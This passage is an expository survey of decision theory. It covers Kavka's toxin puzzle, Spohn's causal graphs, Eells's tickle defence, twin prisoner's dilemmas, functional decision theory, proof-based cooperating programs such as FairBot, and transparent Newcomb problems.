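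Kavka thought that a rational person could not win the money. By the next afternoon, drinking can only make them ill, so a rational person will not drink, and someone who knows this at midnight cannot sincerely intend to drink. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that a person who has sincerely formed the intention should afterwards consider only acts compatible with it, and should therefore drink.

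In the toxin puzzle, a brain scanner that detects intentions takes the predictor's place. Kavka assumed that the scanner never errs, as Wapner (2024) points out, but current estimates put lie detection's accuracy at 70% to 80% for both true and false statements. The puzzle still arises with a fallible scanner, just as Newcomb's problem still arises with a fallible predictor.

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, uses the toxin puzzle to argue that a causal decision theorist should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but came to see the two-boxers' complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality as self-pitying. His argument depends on separating the decision from the act and asking when each happens.

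### Before or after the scan

In Spohn's version, the prize is $10,000 and the illness lasts a few hours. The simplest causal graph has two unconnected arrows, one from drinking to how the person feels and one from the scan to the reward. On this graph, illness is the only effect of drinking, so it is better not to drink, whatever the scan showed.

The graph leaves out the intention, which is what the billionaire is paying for. Spohn therefore adds a node for the decision, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention and then causes the act. He calls a graph with such a node *reflexive*, because it represents an agent who reflects on the causes of their own acts.

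Suppose the person decides only when the glass is in front of them. The scan is already over, so the decision has an arrow to the act but none to the scan. Deciding not to drink lets them avoid the illness without losing anything.

If the person decides before midnight, the decision is a common cause of the scan result and the act. Suppose the scanner is right 90% of the time and the illness is as bad as losing $500. If the person instead decides after the scan, there is some fixed chance p that they have already earned the reward.

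| When the person decides | Value of deciding to drink | Value of deciding not to drink |
|---|---|---|
| After the scan | p × $10,000 − $500 | p × $10,000 |
| Before the scan | $8,500 | $1,000 |

Even if the scanner were right only 70% of the time, an early decision to drink would be worth $6,500, compared with $3,000 for an early decision not to. All the arrows in the early-decision graph run forwards in time and represent ordinary causes. Spohn concludes that the person should decide to drink, and should drink the next day without thinking about it further. For him, being decided includes intending to keep to the decision and refusing to reconsider it.

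### The shadow arrow

Most decision theorists draw graphs without a decision node. Spohn asks what the early-decision graph turns into when this node is removed.

Removing a variable from a causal graph can create new arrows among the variables that remain. If A causes C and C causes B, removing C leaves an arrow from A to B. If C is a common cause of A and B, removing it leaves an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later, because they are still correlated and nothing else in the smaller graph explains the correlation. By the second rule, removing the decision would leave an arrow from the scan to the act. But an agent who evaluates an act by intervening on it deletes all arrows into the act, including this one, so the graph would no longer show any connection between drinking and the reward.

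Spohn therefore modifies the rule so that when he removes a decision node, the new arrow always starts at the act, even if the variable at the other end came earlier. He argues that the timing of the decision's other effects makes no difference to the causal structure. If the scanner detected the decision after the person drank, the ordinary rule would produce and keep an arrow from the act to the scan. Spohn sees no reason to treat an earlier scan differently.

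The smaller graph then has an arrow from drinking in the afternoon to a scan the night before. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow", which is all that remains of their common cause, the decision, when the graph omits it. The arrow doesn't represent backward causation, though it looks as if it does.

The modified rule carries Spohn's conclusion that drinking is best over to the smaller graph, but in the full early-decision graph that conclusion already depends on the agent intervening on the decision. An agent who intervenes on the act instead cuts the arrow from the decision to the act, and finds that not drinking the toxin avoids the illness without affecting the scan. Spohn's theory is causal in the sense that it counts only ordinary effects, but it differs from standard CDT about what the agent controls. MacDermott and colleagues found something similar in Newcomb's problem, where a causal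 agent who intervenes on the decision rule takes one box, although a decision rule, unlike a decision in Spohn's sense, doesn't happen at a particular time.

An EDT agent who has not learned the result of the scan will drink, because drinking is evidence that the scanner detected an intention to drink. In Kavka's version, the agent can check the bank balance before deciding whether to drink. If the agent does so, drinking provides no further evidence about the reward, and EDT, like CDT, recommends against it. An FDT agent drinks even after seeing the money, provided that the scanner detected what the agent's decision rule would yield.

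### From the toxin to the boxes

Spohn draws the same graph for Newcomb's problem, with arrows from the decision to both the prediction and the act. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, deciding to take one box has an expected value of $900,000 and deciding to take both has an expected value of $101,000. A causal decision theorist who accepts this graph and evaluates decisions rather than acts should therefore take one box.

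This does not commit Spohn to following every correlation, as EDT does. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person with the desire should smoke. If instead the desire itself caused cancer, by some route that does not involve smoking, he says a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. This is less convincing as advice to someone who already has the desire, since abstaining would not undo the harm.

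Newcomb's problem raises a similar worry about timing. The billionaire asks for a decision by midnight, but a participant may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that a rational participant was committed to taking one box all along, just by being rational, and discovers this by deliberating. He compares the commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without having thought about it. He admits that being committed without having considered the question sounds strange and "may be the weak part" of his account of Newcomb's problem. He insists that it is the only weak part, and that his account of the toxin puzzle doesn't need it.

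### Eells's graph and the tickle defence

Ellery Eells had already included the decision in a graph of Newcomb's problem in a 1982 book, but with different arrows. In his graph, an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act but does not influence the prediction.

| Causal graph | Best choice if the agent intervenes on the act | Best choice if the agent intervenes on the decision |
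|---|---|---|
| Eells: an unknown factor causes the prediction and the decision | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Spohn: the decision causes the prediction | Both boxes | One box |

A CDT agent who accepts Eells's graph therefore takes both boxes. More surprisingly, Eells argued that an EDT agent should too. Philosophers call his argument the "tickle" defence, after an illustration. Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you know whether you feel it, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. In statistical terms, the tickle *screens off* the choice from the contents.

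Real participants feel no such tickle, but Eells thought that knowledge of their own beliefs and desires would serve the same purpose. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the unknown common cause, A the act and S the state of the box. Eells assumes that C can influence a rational agent's act only by influencing the agent's beliefs and desires. For an agent who knows T, the presence or absence of C then makes no difference to the probability of the act:

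P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so the act is not evidence about C either. The act was evidence about the box only through C, which gives

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

For example, suppose half of all participants lean towards taking one box and half towards taking both. The predictor fills the opaque box for 90% of those who lean towards one box and for 10% of the others. Nearly everyone follows their leaning, and the few exceptions are independent of the forecast. To an outsider, a participant's taking one box is strong evidence that the opaque box is full. But a participant who knows that she leans towards one box already gives a full box a probability of 0.9, and taking both boxes would not lower it. She expects $900,000 from one box and $901,000 from both. A participant who knows that he leans towards both expects $100,000 and $101,000.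 Taking both boxes is therefore better for each of them, even by EDT's standards.

Much depends on the assumption that the common cause works only through beliefs and desires. In Sjölander's definitions, an agent's act follows from its model of the world and the decision theory it applies to that model. Eells thought the common cause could not significantly influence which decision theory the agent applies. According to Khan, he held that a rational agent will believe that whatever made them rational, such as training or genetic make-up, influences how they reason far more than the common cause does. A defender of FDT would reject the restriction to beliefs and desires, because a predictor who can tell one-boxers from two-boxers by how they reason is detecting their decision rules.

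### Does deliberation get there?

The participant who leans towards one box has another difficulty, because her leaning changes when she works out that taking both is better, and what she knew about herself is then out of date. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process to see where such changes lead. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) defends Eells's conclusion with a revised version of Skyrms's model.

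In both models the agent has a changing probability of ending up with both boxes. This probability rises while two-boxing has the higher expected value by EDT's standards, and falls while one-boxing does. Let g be the gap between the probability that the box is full given one-boxing and the probability that it is full given two-boxing. With the usual prizes,

value of both boxes − value of one box = $1,000 − g × $1,000,000

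so the agent moves towards one box when g is above 0.001 and towards both when it is below.

Skyrms assumed that the gap is wide while the agent is undecided and closes as the agent becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent then moves towards taking one box until the gap narrows to 0.001. At that point the two acts are equally good and deliberation stops. The agent is almost sure to take one box but still has what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts out almost certain of taking both boxes becomes fully certain, so EDT and CDT still disagree.

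Huttegger sees no reason for the agent to stop there. As long as the act and the contents of the box are correlated, the agent may learn more by reflecting further, even if both acts currently look equally good. He therefore assumes that the gap keeps closing throughout deliberation, however certain the agent is about the act. An agent who begins with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at first moves towards taking one box. Once the gap falls below 0.001, the agent starts moving towards taking both, and eventually becomes certain of doing so. Khan shows that the exact way the gap closes does not affect this result in Newcomb's problem, but does affect the result in Death in Damascus, where deliberation may never settle.

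Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also advise people whose choices have other causes, or who cannot tell how strong their own desires are. Huttegger replies that it is fairer to compare decision theories in their best versions, with agents who can follow them. But he allows that the theories may still disagree if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how the agent chooses than deliberation can reveal. He says such an agent does not act "with integrity", meaning purely on the agent's own beliefs, desires and decision rule.

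This is a large exception. If the predictor could still do slightly better than chance using facts the agent cannot discover, say with 50.1% accuracy, the gap would be 0.002 and an EDT agent would take one box. A predictor who measures people's brains may well have that advantage.

### Changing one's mind after the prediction

Neal's simpler objection to Spohn is that people can reconsider a long-held view and reach a different conclusion. The second room in his set-up gives them time to do so.

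Spohn discusses the similar case of a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man but two weeks later, for good reasons, no longer wants to. He grants that an outside observer may see two genuine decisions about the same act. But from her own point of view, the woman could not have expected the second decision while making the first, because if she expected to decide again, she had not yet decided.

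That is a good answer for midnight, because someone who plans to reconsider once the money has arrived does not have the intention that the billionaire is paying for. It is less helpful for the following afternoon, when a person who sincerely decided at midnight may still wonder whether to drink. If she reconsiders, she is in the same situation as someone who decides after the scan. By Spohn's own reasoning she should then not drink, so she drinks only if she does not reconsider.

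The question is harder to avoid in Newcomb's problem, because the participant has been given time to consider it. Spohn's own history also supports Neal. He argued for two-boxing for decades before he changed his mind, so a predictor who examined him in those years would hardly have found a standing commitment to take one box.

Spohn could point to the predictor's record. If nine forecasts in ten are correct, changes of mind rarely make them wrong, and something that already exists during the examination must largely determine what people do. But this could be a temperament or a way of reasoning, rather than a decision, that leads people to decide as they later do, including any changes of mind. In that case Eells's graph is right, and a CDT agent takes both boxes even when intervening on the decision. FDT avoids this problem because a decision rule can exist before anyone applies it, so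 the participant need not have decided anything before the examination.

### Signing a contract first

A CDT agent who wants the million can also make sure that reconsidering won't change its choice. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent who can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that imposes a $2,000 fine for taking both boxes. The transparent box holds only $1,000, so once the agent has signed, taking one box is better by $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty, however often the agent reconsiders. If the agent signs before the prediction, the predictor forecasts one-boxing and puts the million in the opaque box.

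The expected values below assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time about agents who do not sign.

| Plan | Value under CDT | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign and take both boxes | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse and take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Refuse and take both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |

The CDT agent signs and then takes one box. The EDT agent refuses because it would take one box even without the contract. An FDT agent would presumably refuse for the same reason. If the offer comes after the prediction, the CDT agent also refuses, since signing can no longer affect what is in the box.

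The CDT agent's figure of $501,000 for refusing the contract and taking both boxes assumes an even chance that the box is full. That is too high, because the predictor would almost certainly foresee the two-boxing. Everitt and colleagues' version of CDT doesn't account for this, because it does not treat the agent's own future acts as evidence. On their figures, the agent would pay up to $499,000 for the contract. A CDT agent who could predict their own two-boxing would expect only $11,000 from refusing, and so would pay up to $989,000.

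## Twin prisoners: dependence without causation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can see or influence the other's choice. Each wants only a high payoff for itself. The payoffs used here are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You 2, twin 2 | You 0, twin 3 |
| You defect | You 3, twin 0 | You 1, twin 1 |

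The other player is a copy of you who reasons as you do. Nobody fills any boxes, and the twin may choose before you, at the same time or after you.

Let m be the probability that the two choices match. For an EDT agent, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m. Cooperating is better when m is above 0.75. If m is 0.9, for example, the values are 1.8 and 1.2.

A CDT agent evaluates both acts using the same probability p that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1. Defecting gains 1 whatever the twin does, so the agent defects. Two CDT agents who play each other get 1 each, while two EDT agents who expect their choices to match get 2 each.

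### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem. To make this visible, he changed the payoffs. Each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box. A prisoner who leaves the money gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. Three statements then describe the situation of either prisoner:

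- The prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it.
- The prisoner may also receive a million, but nothing the prisoner does now affects whether that happens.
- The million arrives if and only if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000.

The first two statements are also true of Newcomb's problem. The third becomes the statement that the participant gets the million if and only if the predictor forecasts that the participant will leave the $1,000.

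Lewis removes this difference by arguing that a prediction need not come before the choice. Scientists, for example, credit a new theory with predicting phenomena that they had already observed. The choice must not influence the prediction, but predicting in advance is only one good way to ensure this. The predictive process may therefore run "before, during, or after" the choice. The assistant who fills the box after the choice, using only old examination notes, meets Lewis's condition, but the observer who watches the choice does not.

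The money only has to depend on some process whose result could justify a prediction, even if nobody forms a belief about what the participant will do. Lewis's main example is a simulation, in which someone builds a replica of the participant, puts it in a replica of the situation and sees what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could also be a poor replica, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

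Lewis works out how reliable the replica must be for EDT and CDT to disagree. Let r be the value of the $1,000 divided by the value of the million. An EDT agent leaves the $1,000 when the replica's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. This is the average of the probability that the replica is right if the agent takes the $1,000 and the probability that it is right if the agent leaves it. With Newcomb's prizes, the threshold is 0.5005. In the table above, defecting gains 1 and the twin's cooperation is worth 2, so r is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.75.

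Because the threshold applies to an average, the twin does not have to match both acts equally well. Suppose the twin matches 95% of the time if you cooperate but only 60% of the time if you defect. Cooperating is then worth 1.9 and defecting 1.8, so EDT recommends cooperating. But if each twin's choice is effectively an independent coin toss, they match only half the time, and EDT, like CDT, recommends defecting.

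Some philosophers deny that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. Badici (2023) discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the agents know in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*. José Luis Bermúdez also challenged Lewis's argument, and Céspedes (2013) defended it against him in *There are replicas and replicas*. Ordinary prisoners may have no idea how alike they are, but twins know this by stipulation, so differences in knowledge matter less in their case.

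Lewis would defect however alike the two prisoners were, because his choice has no effect on whether the other prisoner cooperates. He would take both boxes for the same reason. He also uses the identity of the two problems to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too strange to learn from, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

The 2026 post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* uses the irrelevance of timing to argue against CDT. In its example, a predictor runs a calculation before the agent chooses, runs it again afterwards, and finally looks at the choice itself. The post claims that a CDT agent cannot model all three as giving the same answer. This is too strong, because a CDT agent can fully expect them to agree, although it lets only the third answer vary when it compares its options.

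Lewis's argument also makes it harder to say which act comes first in logical order. Your act is the choice in your Newcomb problem and the prediction in your twin's. If your act came before your twin's because your twin serves as your predictor, your twin's act would also come before yours, because you serve as your twin's predictor.

### Changing one copy or the shared code

MacDermott and colleagues model the twins as two programs compiled from identical source code. Each agent knows that the code gives both the same decision rule, but can find out what the rule does only by deciding. "Changing the agent's rule" can then mean two things.

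A physical intervention changes the compiled rule on one machine. In the graph, arrows run from the source code to each agent's compiled rule, and from each rule to that agent's act. Intervening on your rule cuts the arrow from the source code to it, so the twin's rule doesn't change.

A logical intervention instead supposes that the source code compiles differently wherever anyone compiles it. The graph now has an arrow from your rule to your twin's, so changing your rule also changes your twin's.

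Suppose your machine works perfectly, but your twin's machine reverses the program's output one time in ten. Before deciding, you think the program is equally likely to yield either act.

| Kind of agent | What the agent does in the graph | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | 1.8 | 1.2 | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act | 2p | 2p + 1 | Defect |
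| Causal agent that chooses a rule | Intervenes on one compiled rule | 2p | 2p + 1 | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes on what the shared code yields | 1.8 | 1.2 | Cooperate |

EDT again gives the same answer on either graph. A causal agent that chooses a rule instead of an act takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor examines its rule. The twin never examines anything, so choosing a rule makes no difference here. To cooperate, the agent also needs a logical arrow in its graph.

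### A variable for the output of a computation

Before FDT, Yudkowsky put such a variable into causal graphs in his 2010 timeless decision theory. Its agent chooses as if it were settling the output of the abstract computation it carries out. The graph has a node for that output, with arrows to the agent's act and to every other physical process that carries out the same computation. Like the sum that the two calculators compute, the node has no date. FDT keeps this node and is also updateless, but being updateless makes no difference to twins who observe nothing before they choose.

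In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent's world model includes variables for the values of mathematical functions. One of them stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure, given its present beliefs and observations. The agent can include this variable without knowing its value, and a standard programming technique called quining lets a program contain an accurate description of itself. The agent sets the variable first to "cooperate" and then to "defect", works out what would follow in each case, and outputs whichever is better.

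In FDT, neither twin's act comes logically before the other, because both follow from the output of one computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the computation to a type and the acts to its tokens. The word "tree", for example, contains two tokens of the letter type "e". A CDT agent intervenes on one token, its own act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that all instances of the function change together in the hypothetical situations an FDT agent considers.

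Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and treat causal dependence as a special case of it. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, the writing depends causally on the calculation. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, since buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. In their more unusual example, humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic separately have built calculators on opposite sides of the universe. The outputs still agree, although nothing in one calculator's history need have influenced the other.

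In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw* (1991), John Leslie imagines a similar case in which a person has an exact double in the other half of the universe. If the person throws a stone at a bird, the double does too, and a second bird dies. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the second death. He accepts that it is not true causation but says it is just as good for getting things done. Lewis would reply, as he did about the prisoners, that the double will throw or not regardless of what the person does.

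EDT and FDT can also disagree about twins, depending on where chance enters. Suppose each twin's machine independently reverses the program's output with probability 0.2, and the agent again initially thinks cooperative and uncooperative code equally likely. The two acts match if neither machine errs or both do, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This is below 0.75, so an EDT agent defects, valuing cooperating at 1.36 and defecting at 1.64.

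An FDT agent evaluates the shared output instead. If the output is "cooperate", the twin cooperates with probability 0.8 and the agent defects by accident with probability 0.2, so the expected payoff is 2 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8. If the output is "defect", the expected payoff is 2 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2. FDT recommends cooperation as long as each machine errs less than half the time, but EDT stops recommending it once the error rate passes about 15%.

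### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

Twins share a computation, but different programs can also depend on each other if each can read the other's source code. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* traces research on such programs to Tennenholtz (2004), who built on an idea from Howard (1988). The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This approach is fragile because even a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation.

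In 2014, Barasz and colleagues studied programs that look for proofs instead. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the opponent always defects, no such proof exists (provided the proof system is sound), so FairBot defects too.

When two FairBots meet, both proof searches succeed, even though each program needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", the theorem implies that the system can also prove S. Here S is the statement that both programs cooperate.

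1. Suppose S is provable. Each program's search will then find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each program cooperates when it finds such a proof, so S is true.
3. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

This argument assumes unlimited searches, but Critch extended the result in 2019 to programs with limited resources. The two programs need not have the same code or run at the same time.

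Each program cooperates because the other will, so the dependence seems to run in a circle, which a causal graph does not allow. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could also draw the twins' rules as causing each other, but they avoid this by drawing the graph from one agent's viewpoint. On your graph the arrow runs from your rule to your twin's, and on your twin's graph it runs the other way.

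Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, considered the same solution for the two FairBots. He accepted that the order might differ between agents' perspectives, but he thought the loop was an important part of the structure and that separate graphs would lose it.

### An abstract act before the prediction

Garrabrant hopes to resolve such loops by separating a detailed event from a coarser, abstract version of it that comes earlier. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the act comes before the box is filled, and the detailed physical act comes after. With the FairBots, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before either program runs. He sees the same pattern in ordinary planning, where a rough model of the consequences comes before the choice and the real consequences come after it.

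Let X be a complete description of what a participant does, including which hand reaches for the box and when. Let A be only whether the participant takes one box or two, and let P be the prediction. Garrabrant would like the order to be A, then P, then X.

The causal graphs in this debate come mainly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Garrabrant argues that they cope badly when one variable is a coarse version of another. X determines A, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed X to the coarse A, which is the wrong direction for his purpose. Determinism also hides evidence about the direction of arrows. Researchers normally infer direction partly from which correlations disappear once they know the value of some other variable. But once they know X, A has only one possible value, so it cannot be correlated with anything, whatever the true order is.

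One could draw the arrow from A to X, but one can always add a second copy of A after X, calculated from X. The two copies never differ, so the second adds no new possibilities. Garrabrant asks what would then prevent someone from swapping them, which would put the copy calculated from the finished act before the prediction.

His later theory of finite factored sets replaces the arrows with a list of independent factors that describe the situation. A variable's *history* is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another, or at the same time, if its history is contained in the other's. Since X determines A, A's history is always contained in X's, so A, the coarse version, can never come later than X. But whether A also comes before the prediction depends on the choice of factors, which the definition alone does not determine.

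### Supposing that a function has a different output

An FDT agent compares what would happen if its decision function yielded "cooperate" with what would happen if it yielded "defect". A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so one of these suppositions is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. Philosophers call statements about what would follow from an impossibility *counterpossibles*. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and consider this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

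Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), gives three reasons to think the problem is serious. First, mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction from it, and a contradiction implies everything. By that standard, if the function had yielded "defect", the twin would have both defected and cooperated.

Schwarz's second worry is that supposing the function has a different output would violate the ordinary rules of probability. An agent who supposes this presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies the function's actual output. The agent would then be certain of some facts but not of what follows from them.

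He also asks whether the function's outputs in other problems would change if its output in this one were different. If they would, an agent might choose an act here because a different act would have a better result in another problem.

The change can also spread to other people. In one of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having one. A commenter objected that if sons were certain to choose as their fathers did, the case would need an endless line of such fathers. Schwarz replied that he had meant the dependence to be only probable.

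Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be necessarily true. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a certain predictor would respond to a different output. This defence is reasonable for an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do, but weaker for one that can already derive this.

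Schwarz suggests supposing something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who cooperates". Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to whatever algorithm the agent has in the situation under discussion, so the agent can coherently imagine having one with a different output. The agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain which function it runs and keeps that certainty fixed while imagining a different output. Kocurek thinks this rarely applies to humans but may apply to artificial agents that can read their own source code. He is a causal decision theorist, but he argues that FDT would still recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem on this reading.

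The twin case is harder for this proposal. If you had a different algorithm, a predictor who examined you would have found it. Your twin would also have a different algorithm if the difference came from your shared source code, but not if it arose only on your machine. The humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic separately have no shared source code. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object that an agent who imagines using another function must also imagine every predictor of the original function responding as if that function had changed. The contingent reading removes the impossibility, but it doesn't settle whether to use the physical or the logical graph.

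Kocurek also answers the worry about probabilities. When an agent supposes something contradictory, a theorist can treat the agent as giving words such as "not" an unusual meaning. The theorist still uses the usual meanings to state the rules of probability, and the agent's credences can obey those rules. Such suppositions can therefore be coherent, but Kocurek acknowledges that his account is incomplete because it does not settle which reinterpretations an agent should consider.

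Schwarz doubts that twins need a new decision theory. If each twin cared about the other's payoff as much as its own, it would add the two payoffs together. Cooperating would then be worth 4 and defecting 3 if the other cooperates, and 3 and 2 if the other defects, so a CDT agent would cooperate. This is a sensible way to design agents that get on well together, but it leaves open what a twin who cares only about its own payoff should do. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents may often do better on average than selfish CDT agents, but he doesn't think this shows that the FDT agents' choices are rational.

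### Which processes compute the same function

An agent that can suppose a different output still has to know which other processes would change with its own. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different algorithms if it means "negative". In his view, there are only two physical processes and a choice about how to interpret them. A loose standard for treating algorithms as the same would also produce too many matches. If some part of the US economy happened to mirror the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

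*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid the question of what an algorithm really is. Let f be the agent's function from inputs to outputs, and g the function that describes some other process. The two match if there is a relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

For the calculators, φ leaves the sums unchanged and adds or removes the minus sign. The relabelling may group many physical states and leave out some inputs. An agent of this kind starts with what CDT recommends and departs from it only if it finds a match it can use to do better. With a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, it finds such a match and cooperates. Nobody has proposed a usable match with the US economy, so the agent ignores the possibility of one.

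This handles the minus signs well, but the formula expresses only a correspondence between two functions. To use it, the agent must judge what the other process would have done if the agent's output had been different, which brings back the question of counterfactuals. The post relies on ordinary evidence and common sense for these judgements, and says that agents with different abilities can be expected to reach different decisions. It concedes that people may be using their own judgement to settle what the algorithm ought to settle.

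MacAskill's other objections concern predictors who do not run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might go by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT then recommends two-boxing, as it does for the predictor who goes by age, sex and education. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, if a stranger matches your choices 80% of the time only because you grew up in the same town, EDT recommends cooperating, but FDT recommends defecting unless growing up there gave you both the same way of reasoning. Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept such results. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

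MacAskill also imagines a series of processes, each slightly more like a predictor than the last. At some point FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, though the physical difference is tiny. The switch can be less arbitrary if the agent is unsure whether the dependence exists. Suppose the twin's choice either depends completely on the same function as yours, with probability q, or does not depend on it at all. The expected payoff of cooperating then exceeds that of defecting by 2q − 1, which grows smoothly with q, and the recommendation changes at q = 0.5. With Newcomb's prizes and an otherwise perfect predictor, it changes at q = 0.001. But this reply assumes that there is a fact about whether the dependence exists, which MacAskill denies.

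In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog called FDT so underspecified that it gives no real recommendations. MacDermott and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to FDT, suggest that a version of EDT that conditions on the decision rule is probably an adequate substitute. It seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the one in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. To decide whether to cooperate with a twin, an agent using this version of EDT needs only statistics about how agents with various rules, and their copies, have behaved. The agent does not need to know what would happen if a function had a different output.

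## Transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging: deciding before or after observing

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent acts before learning what the predictor did. Suppose instead that both boxes are transparent, and the agent sees $1,000 in the first and $1,000,000 in the second before deciding whether to take both or only the second. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006. Their predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only the second.

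When the boxes are transparent, the causal graph needs a new arrow from the contents of the second box to the act. In the original problem, the prediction and the act share a cause, but neither influences the other. In the transparent version, the prediction determines what the agent sees in the second box, and what the agent sees can change the act. For example, an agent who takes only the second box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty would switch to taking both if someone secretly emptied it beforehand. The prediction therefore comes before the act causally as well as in time. The decision rule still comes before the prediction, because the predictor works out what the rule yields for the input "full". The agent later applies the same rule to what it actually sees.

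### Choosing with the million in view

If an agent can see the million, EDT and CDT each value taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,001,000. The CDT agent takes both boxes for the same reason as in the original problem. The EDT agent took one box in the original problem because doing so was evidence that the hidden box held the million. Now that it can see the contents, its choice gives no further evidence about them, so it takes both boxes too.

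Agents who reason like this seldom see the million. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that every agent takes the thousand if the second box turns out to be empty. The two possible responses to a full box then have these expected payoffs:

one box when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

both boxes when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they are not rich. EDT's defenders can use this argument against CDT in the original problem, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that it counts equally against EDT when the boxes are transparent. Schwarz considers it a bad argument in both cases, for the reason his game with the "dark" and "blonde" buttons illustrates.

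An FDT agent, by contrast, does not assume in its calculation that the box is full, even after seeing that it is. Its decision function has one output for the input "full" and another for the input "empty", and on seeing a full box the agent intervenes on the output for "full". It therefore calculates the same expected values as above, $990,010 for leaving the thousand and $11,000 for taking it, and leaves the thousand.

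Oddly, when the agent considers taking both boxes, it mostly imagines facing an empty box, where it would never carry out its response to a full one. Schwarz objects that FDT can evaluate an act by considering only situations in which nobody performs it. He recommends that its defenders talk about what would happen if FDT's output for this problem were "both", rather than what would happen if the agent took both boxes.

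Yudkowsky and Soares try to make one-boxing seem less strange by comparing it with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver offers an agent dying in the desert a lift to the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. Agents who know this about themselves cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. If rescue is worth $1,000,000, the payoffs match those of the transparent boxes.

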